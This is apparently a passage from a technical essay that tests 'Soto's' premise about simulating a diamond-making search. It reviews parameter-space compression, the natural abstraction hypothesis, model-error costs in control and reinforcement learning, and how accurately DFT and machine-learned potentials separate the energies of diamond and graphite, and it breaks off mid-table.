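Physicists have found that the physical world has many irrelevant variables, which can make a model simpler in two ways. *Invariance before structure* (2026), a paper on how networks learn, uses the term state-space compression for cases where a coarse description of a system's state predicts its future better than its microscopic parts do. In parameter-space compression, the system's large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the numbers in its microscopic laws. Soto's simulator needs both, because it starts from coarse facts about the universe and replaces quantum mechanics with simpler rules.

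*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows how the second kind arises in diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through still water. In the paper's model, all particles start at one site in a long row. At each step, a particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right, with probabilities given by seven parameters, θ₋₃ to θ₃.

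After one step, the share of particles at each site is simply one of the seven parameters. Anyone who wants to predict the result needs all of them, and an error in one matters as much as an equal error in another. After many steps, three combinations describe almost everything about the cloud of particles:

- The sum of the parameters gives the rate at which particles appear or disappear. If the sum is 1, their number stays constant.
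- The average hop, v = Σ μθ_μ, gives the drift of the whole cloud, where μ is the length of a hop and is negative to the left.
- The variance of a hop, D = Σ μ²θ_μ − v², gives the rate of spreading, or diffusion constant.

Suppose that under a "uniform" rule a particle makes each of the seven moves with probability 1/7. Under a "gapped" rule it never moves exactly two sites, and makes each of the other five moves with probability 1/5. Both rules have zero drift and a variance of 4. After one step they are easy to tell apart, because 29% of the particles are two sites from the start under the uniform rule and none are under the gapped rule. After 100 steps, both groups of particles have a standard deviation of 20 sites, and the number of particles back at the starting site differs by about 0.04%.

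Machta and colleagues measured how much each combination matters with the Fisher information matrix, which shows how easily someone could detect a small change in the parameters from the resulting data. Its eigenvalues give the amount of information about each independent combination. At late times and without drift, they follow

λₙ ∝ t²(N²/Dt)^(n + 1/2)

where t is the number of steps, N is the longest possible hop, and n is 0 for the rate of particle creation, 1 for drift, 2 for the diffusion constant and higher for finer features of the cloud's shape. With N = 3, D = 4 and t = 100, each combination takes about 44 times as much data to measure as the one before it, leaving aside constant factors. The finer features become harder and harder to detect, and an error in them has less and less effect on the prediction.

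The angle between the bonds in a water molecule affects how water molecules collide, and so presumably how fast ink spreads. But as Machta and colleagues note, the angle can't be worked out from a diffusion experiment and isn't needed to predict the spread. A measured diffusion constant is enough. This supports Soto's plan to use measured regularities in place of the underlying quantum behaviour. A review by Abbott, Transtrum and colleagues (2021) describes the same pattern in complex models from biology, economics and engineering, where some combinations of parameters can vary widely with little effect on the predictions.

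Physicists call it universality when many different microscopic models share one macroscopic description. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Near its critical point, the temperature at which large-scale magnetic order appears or vanishes, the model describes the fluctuations in real magnets. It also describes the density fluctuations in a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Magnets and fluids are made of different parts, but near their critical points their large-scale patterns depend on only two combinations of parameters. The critical temperature still depends on the details of each material. It is about 770 °C for iron and about 374 °C for water, and someone who needs it has to measure it or calculate it from those details.

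Machta and colleagues also found that every combination of parameters mattered when they observed the diffusion model or the Ising model at its smallest scale. Some combinations became unimportant only when the researchers let many steps pass or looked at fewer sites. This limits how far the physics supports Soto's premise. A design that assembles diamond atom by atom acts at the scale of a single hop, where the details matter, even though the objective is a mass in tonnes.

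### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Soto cites a broader version of these ideas from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that for most systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. For instance, a distant observer of a box of gas needs its temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth also hypothesizes that many kinds of minds, including artificial ones, will learn to use roughly the same summaries. He argues that such short summaries must be common, because science could not work as it does without them.

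A reader's comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the problem that even the shortest complete summary may be too long to use. A summary that keeps all the relevant information doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but a shorter one must leave something out, and the best choice of what to omit depends on what the summary is for. Another comment gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, whose concepts of space differ so much from those behind modern charts that anthropologists struggled to understand them.

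Wentworth expects this to matter less than it might seem, because information that is relevant to many things in many places is likely to be relevant to whatever a particular agent wants. That is plausible for temperature and pressure, which affect almost any physical project. But it is a claim about what is likely, and a detail that is useless for one goal can decide the outcome for another, as the colour bit does in the gridworld. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of Wentworth's work, also criticises the progress of the research. Soto's premise depends on only a modest part of the hypothesis, because his physicists know the objective in advance. They can choose a summary that suits diamond, whether or not other minds would choose the same one.

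### When a microscopic event decides a macroscopic fact

Suppose a diamond factory makes 1,000 tonnes of diamond if a detector registers the decay of one particular radioactive atom within an hour, and none otherwise. The factory's output depends on a single nucleus, and no list of masses and temperatures would be enough to predict it.

Diffusion erases microscopic differences, but the detector amplifies one, and living things also amplify such differences. In his replies to comments, Wentworth imagines that a single tree is all that remains of the Earth. Much of its DNA sequence would then predict nothing about anything far away. But if there are many genetically similar trees, the parts of the sequence they share give information about whole forests, because reproduction has copied those parts into all of them. Magnets near their critical point are so sensitive to an applied field that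 a very weak one can determine which way a large region ends up pointing. Small errors in a weather forecast also grow with time.

The factory shows that Soto's first premise is false if it means that macroscopic facts about the present always determine how much diamond there will be. But a planner that compares average scores only needs the probability that the atom will decay within the hour, not the time at which it will decay. If the atom has a half-life of one hour, the factory makes 500 tonnes on average, and the planner should prefer it to a factory that always makes 400 tonnes but not to one that always makes 600. A simulator that includes the detector and the measured half-life gets both comparisons right. Soto's averaging over many possible histories could also supply this probability if the atom decays within the hour in about half of them.

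Leaving the event out is much worse than being unsure when it will happen. A simulator without radioactive decay would predict no diamond from this factory and rank it below one that makes a single tonne. The neural network that never learned about picking up the key made the same kind of mistake.

The premise should therefore say that the amount of diamond depends on macroscopic facts and on the probabilities of any microscopic events whose effects are amplified to a macroscopic scale. Physicists could look for existing amplifiers, such as living cells and unstable weather. But a candidate design can also contain its own amplifier, such as a device that measures a single molecule and acts on the result. So the physicists can't list all the relevant details until they know which designs the search will consider.

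## What further gains in accuracy are worth

Once a model includes the details that matter for an objective, its builders still have to decide how accurately to measure them. Measurement errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so one more correct digit takes about a hundred times as much data. The extra digit often improves the plan less than the previous one, because a small error barely moves the planner away from the best plan and a larger error elsewhere can hide the improvement. A modeller with limited data or memory could also have learned something more useful instead.

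### Small errors near the best plan

Without air resistance, a ball thrown from ground level over flat ground travels farthest when thrown at 45 degrees. An error of 1 degree shortens the throw by about 0.06%, 2 degrees by 0.24% and 4 degrees by 0.97%. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, because the graph of distance against angle is flat at its highest point.

The same is true of any smooth score with a rounded peak. If θ* is the best setting of a plan and θ is the setting the planner picks, then near the peak

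loss ≈ ½c(θ − θ*)²

where c measures how sharply the peak curves. There is no term in θ − θ* alone because the slope at the peak is zero. If a model error e shifts the planner's choice by se, the loss is about ½cs²e², so it is proportional to the square of the model error.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved a result of this kind for a standard engineering problem. In linear quadratic control, the next state is the sum of a fixed matrix A times the present state, a fixed matrix B times the action, and random noise. The penalty at each step is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action, so the controller has to keep the state near zero without taking large actions. An engineer who doesn't know A and B can use a method called certainty equivalence, which means estimating them from recorded runs and then designing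 the controller as if the estimates were exact.

Mania and colleagues show that if neither estimate is off by more than ε, the extra cost is at most Cε², where C depends on the system. The best earlier guarantee, in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017), was a bound proportional to ε, for a cautious controller designed to work for every system within the estimated error. Recording ten times as many runs reduces the squared bound to a tenth of its value, but the linear bound only to about a third.

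Both guarantees hold only when ε is small enough, and the squared one needs it to be much smaller. The required size depends on the system, as Mania and colleagues show with a simple pair of systems. The action has a tiny effect on the state in the first system and none in the second, so no controller can keep the second system's state near zero. The two systems can be arbitrarily close, but a model of the second is useless for controlling the first.

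### One variable, recomputed

The simplest version of the problem has a single variable x, which might be how far a machine has drifted from its proper position. Suppose

next x = 1.2x + u + noise

where u is the action and the noise has variance 1. The cost at each step is x² + u². Without control, any drift grows by 20% per step. The best controller sets u = −kx with k ≈ 0.794, which leaves about 41% of the drift after each step.

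Now suppose the engineer's estimate of the coefficient 1.2 is wrong, but the effect of u is known exactly. The table gives the average cost per step that the model predicts for its own best controller and the cost of running that controller on the real system.

| Coefficient in the model | Predicted cost | Real cost | Increase over the lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | unbounded | unbounded |
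| 0.4 | 1.08 | 65.6 | about 3,260% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 8.44 | 332% |
| 0.8 | 1.37 | 2.66 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 2.09 | 7.0% |
| 1.1 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.6% |
| 1.2 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 2.05 | 1.96 | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1.4 | 2.38 | 2.07 | 5.9% |

Near the true value, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Overestimates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 raise the cost by 0.4%, 1.5% and 5.9%. An owner who can accept a 1% loss needs to know the coefficient to within about 0.08, and a perfect estimate would eliminate only that last 1%.

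The average cost grows without limit if the model's coefficient is too far below the true value (under about 0.386) or too far above it (over about 2.53). A model with a coefficient of 0.3, for example, predicts that the drift will mostly die away by itself, so its controller barely pushes, and the drift on the real system grows by about 5% per step. Above 2.53, the controller pushes so hard that x overshoots zero by more each time.

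An exact formula for the extra cost, which Mania and colleagues use in their proof, accounts for both patterns. For this system it comes to

extra cost ≈ 2.95(k − 0.794)² / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

The numerator is the squared error in the controller. The denominator is nearly constant when k is near its best value, so the loss there is roughly proportional to the squared error. As k falls towards 0.2, the denominator approaches zero and the loss grows without limit.

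The example also shows why the earlier bound of twice the score error can be so pessimistic. With a coefficient of 1.3, the model overestimates the cost of the controller it picks by 0.17 and the cost of the best controller by 0.24. The bound would allow a loss of 0.48, but the actual loss is 0.03 because the two errors are in the same direction and mostly cancel when the controllers are compared. The 0.17 error would still matter to a forecaster who needs to know the cost itself.

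The proven guarantees are even more conservative. For this system, Mania and colleagues' general theorem applies only if the coefficient is off by less than about 0.0005, although the real controller stays stable with errors more than a thousand times larger. Mania and colleagues chose a short formula over a tight one. Dean and colleagues' theorem covers errors up to about 0.12. These theorems establish how loss shrinks once a model is accurate enough, but an engineer who used them to decide how accurate the model must be would collect far too much data.

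### Which errors the square applies to

Most models have many parameters, and equal errors in two of them can have very different costs. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, extended the squared law to a class of systems whose behaviour isn't linear. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors in the parameters, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ Σ hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ

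plus terms that shrink with the cube of the error. The weights hᵢⱼ form a matrix called the model-task Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves as each parameter moves away from its true value. A parameter with a large weight needs a careful measurement, and a rough guess will do for one with a weight near zero. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) extends the analysis to a wider class of smooth systems and notes that the matrix need not be positive definite, which means that some combinations of errors may cost nothing to this order of approximation.

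Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one variable and twelve unknown parameters. Ten of the parameters each affect the variable only when it is within 0.1 of a point specific to that parameter. The task is to hold the variable at the first of these points, so the other nine of these parameters are irrelevant to a controller that succeeds.

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared three ways of collecting data before designing the controller. Random actions almost never brought the variable to the first point, so the one local parameter that mattered stayed unknown. A method designed to measure all twelve parameters equally well spent much of its time on the nine irrelevant ones and also failed to produce a good controller. A method that estimated the weights as it went along and collected data where they were large soon produced a nearly optimal controller. The researchers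 also prove that, under some further conditions, no other method could improve on this method's rate of learning by more than a constant factor.

The squared law applies only to smooth problems. Their version assumes that the system responds smoothly to actions, that small changes in the controller's settings have smooth effects, and that performance has a rounded peak at a single best controller. Some of the choices in Soto's diamond search, such as how much material a machine spends on copying itself before it starts making diamond, would probably meet these conditions, but the choice between two entirely different machines would not. Even where the law holds, it gives a threshold only once someone decides how much loss to accept.

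### Independent errors and the error floor

A second reason for diminishing returns comes from the way errors combine. Suppose a thrower's hand is unsteady enough to move the ball's landing point by 10 centimetres in a typical throw, and the simulator's mistakes about the air move it by another 1 centimetre. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the typical total error is not 11 centimetres but

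√(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05

Such errors add in quadrature. Squaring the sum of two errors a and b gives a² + b² + 2ab. The last term is positive about as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero, leaving only the squares.

A perfect simulator would reduce the total error from 10.05 centimetres to 10, an improvement of half a percent. Steadying the hand enough to cut its error from 10 centimetres to 9 would reduce the total to 9.06, an improvement about twenty times as large.

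The error floor is the total error that would remain if the source being improved disappeared. The largest remaining source mostly determines it. The floor is 10 centimetres for the simulator's builders, who have nearly reached it, and 1 centimetre for a coach working on the thrower's hand, who is still far from it. Similarly, some weather models use fewer digits per number because rounding adds little to the much larger errors already present.

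The floor matters even more where the squared law holds. The loss is then proportional to the total squared error, so the contributions from independent sources add up. In the throwing example, those contributions are in the ratio of 100 to 1. If the sources affect different parameters, each contribution is the squared error times its weight. An error of 1 with a weight of 200 adds twice as much loss as an error of 10 with a weight of 1, so the largest error isn't always the one to fix.

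Errors can add up much faster when they share a cause. A hundred independent errors of 1 centimetre add up to about 10 centimetres, but if one wrong constant causes all of them in the same direction, they add up to a metre. Zhu and colleagues' worst case for long plans, where every step's error lowers the score, is of this kind. Dismissing small errors because they add in quadrature assumes that they are independent, and errors that come from the same set of equations often aren't.

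### Choosing what to learn

Another reason to stop improving one part of a model is that a modeller with limited time, data or memory could put the same effort into a different part. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats this choice as a compression problem.

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest number of bits needed to describe something to within a given error, such as a photograph to within a given amount of blur. Arumugam and Van Roy apply it to an agent that starts out unsure which world it is in. A simplified model serves as the compressed description of the true world. The distortion, D, is the square of the largest error that the simplification causes in the planner's value updates. When D = 0, the simplified model is value equivalent to the true world.

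Their agent works in episodes of fixed length. At the start of each one, it draws a possible world from its current beliefs, compresses it to the permitted distortion, works out the best policy for the simplified version and follows that policy. It then updates its beliefs with what it has seen. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. On average over its initial beliefs,

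regret ≤ √(Γ·K·R(D)) + 2KH√D

The symbols have these meanings:

- K is the number of episodes.
- H is the number of steps in each episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 per step.
- D is the distortion that the designer permits.
- R(D) is the least information about the true world that a model with distortion D has to contain, in units of about 1.44 bits.
- Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which is the squared loss in an episode divided by the information gained from it. It is high when the agent pays a lot for what it learns.

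The square-root term is the regret from learning the simplified model, and 2KH√D is the regret from having simplified. Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode, √(Γ·R(D)/K) + 2H√D. The first term shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but the second stays the same, so more episodes can't bring the average below 2H√D.

For example, suppose episodes last 10 steps and Γ is 100. A simple model requires 100 units of information and has a distortion of 0.0001, while a detailed one requires 400 units and has a distortion of 0.000001. Over 10,000 episodes, the bound is 1.2 points per episode for the simple model and 2.02 for the detailed one. Over a million episodes, it is 0.3 for the simple model and 0.22 for the detailed one. The extra accuracy lowers the bound only if the agent uses the model for enough episodes to offset the extra information it has to learn.

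The designer can also start from a storage limit. If the agent can hold only R units of information, the bound has the same form, but R replaces R(D) and D is the smallest distortion achievable with R units.

Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, point out that R(D) never rises as D increases and that its graph is convex. So each additional unit of information reduces the distortion by no more than the one before. In the textbook case of a single quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, each bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. The first bit removes 75% of the original squared error, the second about 19% and the third about 5%.

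This doesn't quite prove that returns in reward diminish, because the bound contains the square root of D. If four equal amounts of information reduced D from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the square root would go from 1 to 0.87, 0.71, 0.5 and 0. The last amount would then reduce the square root nearly four times as much as the first. In the bell-shaped case, the square root halves with each bit, so returns do diminish.

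The bound also depends on what the compression has to preserve. Arumugam and Van Roy first require approximately correct updates for many policies, then only the correct value of each action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If the world has finitely many states and no distortion is allowed, the second requirement gives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of states, rather than with the number itself. With 10,000 states and 10 steps per episode, the second bound is about 32 times smaller, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors and assuming the same Γ.

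The whole analysis assumes that a finite Γ exists for every episode, but Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof to future work. They also leave open how to compute the compressed models in large problems. So the theory explains the trade-off clearly but doesn't yet give a robotics team a procedure to follow. It applies only loosely to Soto's project, where storage is no constraint but the physicists have limited time and sensors.

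### When returns do not diminish

All three arguments have exceptions. In the control example, moving the model's coefficient from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the real cost by less than 2%. An equal improvement from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by 87%, and moving the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.4 turns a runaway machine into a working one. Near a threshold like this, a small gain in accuracy can be worth more than all the earlier gains.

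Even a small error in an estimate can make a controller fail. Dean and colleagues simulated a system with three linked variables, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone, and heavily penalized pushing. They repeated the data collection and controller design 100 times. After 60 recorded runs of six steps each, the controller designed as if its estimates were exact kept the system stable in only about 80 of the 100 cases. A one-variable version of their system fails if the growth factor is estimated as 0.95 instead of 1.01, an error of 0.06, whereas the earlier example could remain stable with an underestimate of 0.8.

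An engineer following the ordinary design process would have had no warning of the failures. As the table shows, a model on the wrong side of the cliff can predict a lower cost than the true model, so an engineer who judged it by predicted cost would think it excellent. When the trusting controller did keep the system stable, it often did better than the cautious ones, as the squared law suggests. The case for caution is therefore strongest when nobody knows how far away the cliff is.

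Further improvements also stay valuable as long as they reduce the largest source of error. If two independent errors have sizes 10 and 1, cutting the larger one to 5 roughly halves the total, from 10.05 to 5.10. The benefit falls off only when the two errors become similar in size. A team that sees no benefit from a better simulator may therefore be improving the wrong part of it, and the same improvement could become valuable after someone fixes a larger error elsewhere.

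Better accuracy can also make new plans possible. Dean and colleagues' cautious method looks for a controller that works for every system within the estimated error. If the error is too large, it finds none and reports that the problem is infeasible. More data narrows the range of systems the controller must handle, but no plan becomes available until that range is small enough. The squared law doesn't account for this kind of gain because it covers only small changes to the chosen plan.

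Soto's claim that accuracy beyond the threshold barely helps is weakest for designs that depend on physics missing from his simulator. He concedes that his search would miss designs based on undiscovered physics, but it would also miss any design that relied on a known effect the physicists had left out. The measured regularities in his simulator cover only materials and conditions that people already know about. If the best way to make diamond involves an arrangement of carbon that nobody has measured, the simulator could be accurate about every familiar process and still rank that design low.

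## Materials facts: diamond and graphite

Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon. In diamond, each atom bonds to four neighbours in a rigid lattice. In graphite, each atom bonds to three neighbours in a flat sheet, and much weaker forces hold the sheets together. A simulator that counts diamond has to tell the two apart and predict when one will turn into the other. Researchers have tried to calculate these basic facts about diamond for decades, so their results are a good test of how easily a simulator can get such facts right.

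### Calculating the energy of a crystal

Given enough heat and time, carbon atoms settle into the arrangement whose energy, adjusted for temperature and pressure, is lowest. In principle, quantum mechanics gives the energy of any arrangement. But the exact equation describes all the electrons together, and the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with their number.

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way around this. It rests on Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn's 1964 proof that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, a single number at each point in space. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid each other, so researchers use approximate formulas called functionals. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform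 gas of the same density. PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof, also uses how steeply the density changes, and SCAN adds the electrons' local kinetic energy. All three are poor at describing dispersion, the weak attraction between separate parts of a material, such as graphite's sheets, so users often add a correction for it. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) reports that DFT takes up to 45% of the processor time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer.

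### A gap of 25 millielectronvolts

Graphite's measured energy is about 25 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom lower than diamond's, a difference close to the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature. Separating diamond into single atoms takes about 7,350 meV per atom, so a calculation has to be accurate to about a third of 1% to resolve the difference, unless its errors for the two crystals cancel.

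In *Cohesion Energetics of Carbon Allotropes* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2014), PBE overstates diamond's binding energy by about 256 meV per atom. Its value for a single sheet of graphite is about 366 meV per atom higher than the measured value for graphite. Most of the error cancels when one energy is subtracted from the other, but the remaining 110 meV is still four times the energy difference between diamond and graphite that the calculation is meant to find.

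A fair comparison must also treat vibration consistently. Atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, and this zero-point energy is 9 or 10 meV per atom higher in diamond than in graphite. The measured 25 meV includes this difference, but most of the calculated figures don't. Gruber and Grüneis (2019), in *Ab-initio calculations of carbon and boron nitride allotropes*, therefore subtracted 9 meV from the measurement and compared their results with the remaining 16 meV. The table gives diamond's energy minus graphite's, with and without zero-point energy. A negative number means that diamond is more stable. For Gruber and Grüneis's methods, the last column adds the 9 meV back.

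| Method | Without zero-point energy (meV per atom) | With zero-point energy (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 16 | 25 |
| LDA | −12 | −3 |
| PBE | 121 | 130 |
| SCAN | 94 | 103 |
| PBE with a dispersion correction | 52 | 61 |
| Coupled cluster | −14 | −5 |
| Quantum Monte Carlo | 17 | 27 |

LDA underestimates the energy gap between diamond and graphite by 28 meV, and PBE overestimates it by 105 meV. PBE still puts the two crystals in the right order because its error happens to widen the gap, while LDA's much smaller error is just large enough to reverse the order. Choosing the method with the smaller error would therefore give the wrong order.

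More elaborate methods don't always do better. HSE06, a functional that takes more computation, gives 49 meV, but adding a dispersion correction changes the result to −30 meV. Coupled cluster calculations, which chemists often treat as the benchmark, work with the joint wavefunction of the electrons instead of their density. They also give diamond a slightly lower energy than graphite, although Gruber and Grüneis say that the remaining numerical errors are too large to determine which is lower. Quantum Monte Carlo, which samples the electrons' positions at random, comes closest to the measurement. But its statistical uncertainty is about 11 meV, and Shin and colleagues themselves call the agreement fortuitous because other errors remain.

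Some gaps of this size are easy to calculate. Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, has the same four-bonded atoms as ordinary diamond stacked in a different order, and its energy is about 30 meV per atom higher. All eleven methods that Gruber and Grüneis tried gave values between 24 and 37 meV. The two crystals have the same kind of bonds, so each method makes nearly the same error in both. Graphite has different bonds, so a method's errors for graphite and diamond don't match.

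### The pressure that favours diamond

Diamond is denser than graphite, so pressure favours it. Each atom takes up about 8.5 cubic ångströms in graphite and 5.5 in diamond (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The pressure at which the two forms are equally stable is roughly

transition pressure ≈ energy difference / volume difference

For 25 meV and 3 cubic ångströms, this is about 1.3 gigapascals (GPa), or 13,000 times atmospheric pressure. Experimental estimates, extrapolated to low temperature, range from about 0.7 to 1.4 GPa.

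Pickard, Salamat and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Nitride Frameworks and Dense Crystalline Polymorphs*, calculated the transition pressure with five functionals. LDA gave −1 GPa, so diamond would be the stable form even at zero pressure. PBE gave 6 GPa, or 2 GPa with a dispersion correction. PBEsol, a version of PBE adjusted for solids, gave 0.7 GPa. These figures leave out zero-point energy, which would add about 0.5 GPa to each.

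The spread is even wider among functionals that include dispersion from the start. Berland, Arter and colleagues (2014), in *van der Waals density functionals built upon the electron-gas tradition*, got 11 and 15 GPa from two older functionals of this kind. A newer one gave 0.09 GPa, or 0.4 GPa when they changed how the calculation represents the innermost electrons.

Whether these errors matter depends on the pressure. Each gigapascal shifts the comparison by about 19 meV per atom in diamond's favour. At 10 GPa, diamond is more stable by about 160 meV, so even PBE gets the order right. At 3 GPa, diamond is more stable by about 31 meV, and LDA is right and PBE wrong, the reverse of the result at zero pressure. At 1.2 GPa, the gap is under 3 meV, and none of the methods in the table is reliable enough to tell which form is stable. The accuracy threshold for identifying the stable form therefore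 ranges from over 100 meV at 10 GPa to under 3 meV at 1.2 GPa.

### Why diamonds last

At atmospheric pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond. Diamond survives because its atoms would have to pass through arrangements of much higher energy to become graphite. Gruber and Grüneis calculated this barrier for several paths, and the same path had the lowest barrier with every method they tried. In it, graphite's flat sheets pucker and bond to each other. The top of that path is 329 to 530 meV per atom above graphite, depending on the density functional, and 385 meV with coupled cluster.

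A diamond turning into graphite would follow the same path in reverse, so its barrier is measured from diamond's energy. Subtracting the differences in the table from the corresponding barriers gives 341 meV for LDA, 302 for PBE, 328 for SCAN and 399 for coupled cluster. All four methods give a large barrier between the two crystals, although they differ on which one is more stable.

These figures are per atom, and an atom can't turn into graphite alone. If 100 atoms had to change together, the barrier would be about 34 electronvolts with LDA and 40 with coupled cluster, well over a thousand times the thermal energy at room temperature. The chance of getting over a barrier falls exponentially with its height, so the two methods predict rates that differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁸. But both rates are so low that no diamond would convert in the age of the universe. This estimate is crude because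 the whole crystal changes at once in Gruber and Grüneis's model, while a real change would probably start at a surface or a defect, where the barrier is lower. Even so, geologists have found diamonds more than three billion years old.

Almost any of these methods is accurate enough to predict whether a stockpile of diamond will last, but an engineer running a press near the transition pressure needs to know the energy difference between diamond and graphite to within a few meV.

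Even with exact energies, the engineer couldn't always predict which form will grow, because energy barriers affect that too. Pickard and colleagues squeezed a carbon nitride to about 50 GPa and heated it to about 1,500 kelvin. Its diffraction pattern matched a crystal they had predicted, but according to their calculations that crystal is the most stable form only between 2 and 11 GPa. Manufacturers also grow diamond from hot gas at less than atmospheric pressure, where graphite is the stable form. A simulator that always put carbon into its lowest-energy form would predict that this process produces no diamond.

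### Machine-learned potentials and their error floor

DFT routinely handles several hundred atoms, but simulating how a diamond cracks or grows can take many thousands of atoms and a very large number of time steps. Researchers run these larger simulations with machine-learned interatomic potentials. A potential is a formula that calculates an atom's energy from the positions of its neighbours. The simulation works out the force on each atom from how the total energy changes as that atom moves, then uses the forces to move all the atoms forward one small time step. Researchers build a machine-learned potential by fitting a very flexible formula to thousands of energies and forces from DFT.

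Even a perfect fit to PBE data would reproduce PBE's errors. It would overstate graphite's stability relative to diamond by about 105 meV. PBE also gives almost no attraction between the sheets of graphite, so a perfect fit would not hold them together. In *Atomic cluster expansion for quantum-accurate large-scale simulations of carbon*, Qamar, Mrovec and colleagues (2022) fitted their potential to PBE data for 17,293 structures and then added a separate dispersion correction to supply the missing attraction. The corrected functional puts diamond 29 meV above graphite, and their potential matches it closely.

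Qamar and colleagues compared their potential with three earlier ones for carbon. Two of these, GAP20 and PANNA, predict that diamond is much less stable than it really is. Qamar and colleagues attribute this error to the functionals used to generate the training data, so a closer fit to that data would not have helped.

The third potential, TurboGAP, gets the stability of both crystals about right but has the largest error in the barrier between them. The corrected PBE functional gives a barrier of 350 meV per atom. The new potential is within a few meV of that, while PANNA is too high by 95 meV, GAP20 by 97 and TurboGAP by 164. TurboGAP's training data came from PBE with the dispersion correction that Gruber and Grüneis used. Their calculations with that correction give a barrier of 372 meV, so most of TurboGAP's error probably comes from the fit. Qamar and colleagues note that the training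 data for the three older potentials consisted mostly of carbon at densities close to those of ordinary graphite and diamond. A potential fitted to such data can be accurate for both crystals but badly wrong for the structures between them.

All three errors raise the barrier, so none of them would make a simulated diamond crumble. But a simulated press would probably need too much heat or pressure to make diamond.

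Soto's physicists would be better placed than any of these researchers. They could enter the measured energy difference and transition pressure directly, as he suggests doing for other regularities. Physicists also know the equation that governs the electrons in carbon, and the computer in the diamond problem could solve it without approximate functionals, however long that took. His assumption that physicists can get basic facts right is therefore reasonable for ordinary materials. Real researchers have neither advantage when they study a material that nobody has made. Pickard and colleagues had no reliable measurements of dense carbon nitrides. They chose PBEsol because it gave the right transition pressure for carbon, and assumed that it would work for a similar material.

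### Low average error and wrong answers

The usual score for a machine-learned potential is its average error in energy or force on structures left out of the training data. Riebesell and colleagues tested whether a low average error makes a model useful for finding new materials. Models could train on a database of about 154,000 crystals. They then had to predict which crystals in a separate test set were stable, meaning that no combination of other known materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. (By this standard diamond is unstable, since graphite has a lower energy.)

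A model with accurate energies can still produce many false positives, because many candidates lie close to the boundary between stable and unstable. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 30 meV. A crystal 20 meV above the boundary then has about a 25% chance of appearing stable. If 1,000 candidates lie 20 meV above the boundary and 200 lie 20 meV below it, the model will label about 400 stable, and about 250 of those will be unstable.

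DFT has large errors too, but they tend to be similar in competing materials and cancel, as they do for diamond and lonsdaleite. The errors of a machine-learned model are more random, so fewer of them cancel. That is why Riebesell and colleagues think such models are less useful for discovery than their low average errors suggest.

The models were still useful as filters. Among its first 10,000 picks, the best model found stable crystals up to six times as often as random selection. A false positive wastes only one calculation if a DFT check follows, but much more if a laboratory tries to make the crystal. The correct answers in this test are PBE energies, so a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with PBE.

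A potential used in a simulation has to do more than rank crystals, because its errors also affect where the atoms go next. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) proves that a simulation can spend almost all its time in the wrong states even when the potential's average errors in energy and force are arbitrarily small. For example, a potential might assign far too low an energy to an arrangement that hardly ever appears in the test data. The error barely changes the average, but a simulation that reaches the arrangement can get stuck there. The proof shows only that low average errors don't rule out such failures, and the paper also gives conditions that do rule them out.

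In *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons*, Hart, Brookes and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose potentials trained on many elements and found errors of this kind in carbon. MatterSim had the lowest force errors for diamond-like carbon, but if diamond is compressed strongly enough in a MatterSim simulation, its energy falls when it should rise, so an impossible crushed form looks stable. UMA had the lowest force errors for graphite-like carbon, but it gave a pair of carbon atoms two resting separations besides the correct one, so Hart and colleagues left it out of their later simulations. They don't reject a potential because of flaws that appear only under extreme compression, since a simulation at ordinary pressure is unlikely to reach them, though a search through designs for dense carbon might.

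They then used four of the potentials to melt carbon, cool it quickly and reheat it, with five runs at each of seven densities. Every run with pure carbon finished, but many runs broke down when they added oxygen and hydrogen, as in the porous carbon used in supercapacitors.

| Potential | Force error, diamond-like carbon | Force error, graphene oxide | Failed runs out of 35, with oxygen and hydrogen |
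|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MH-1 | 15% | 13% | 0 |
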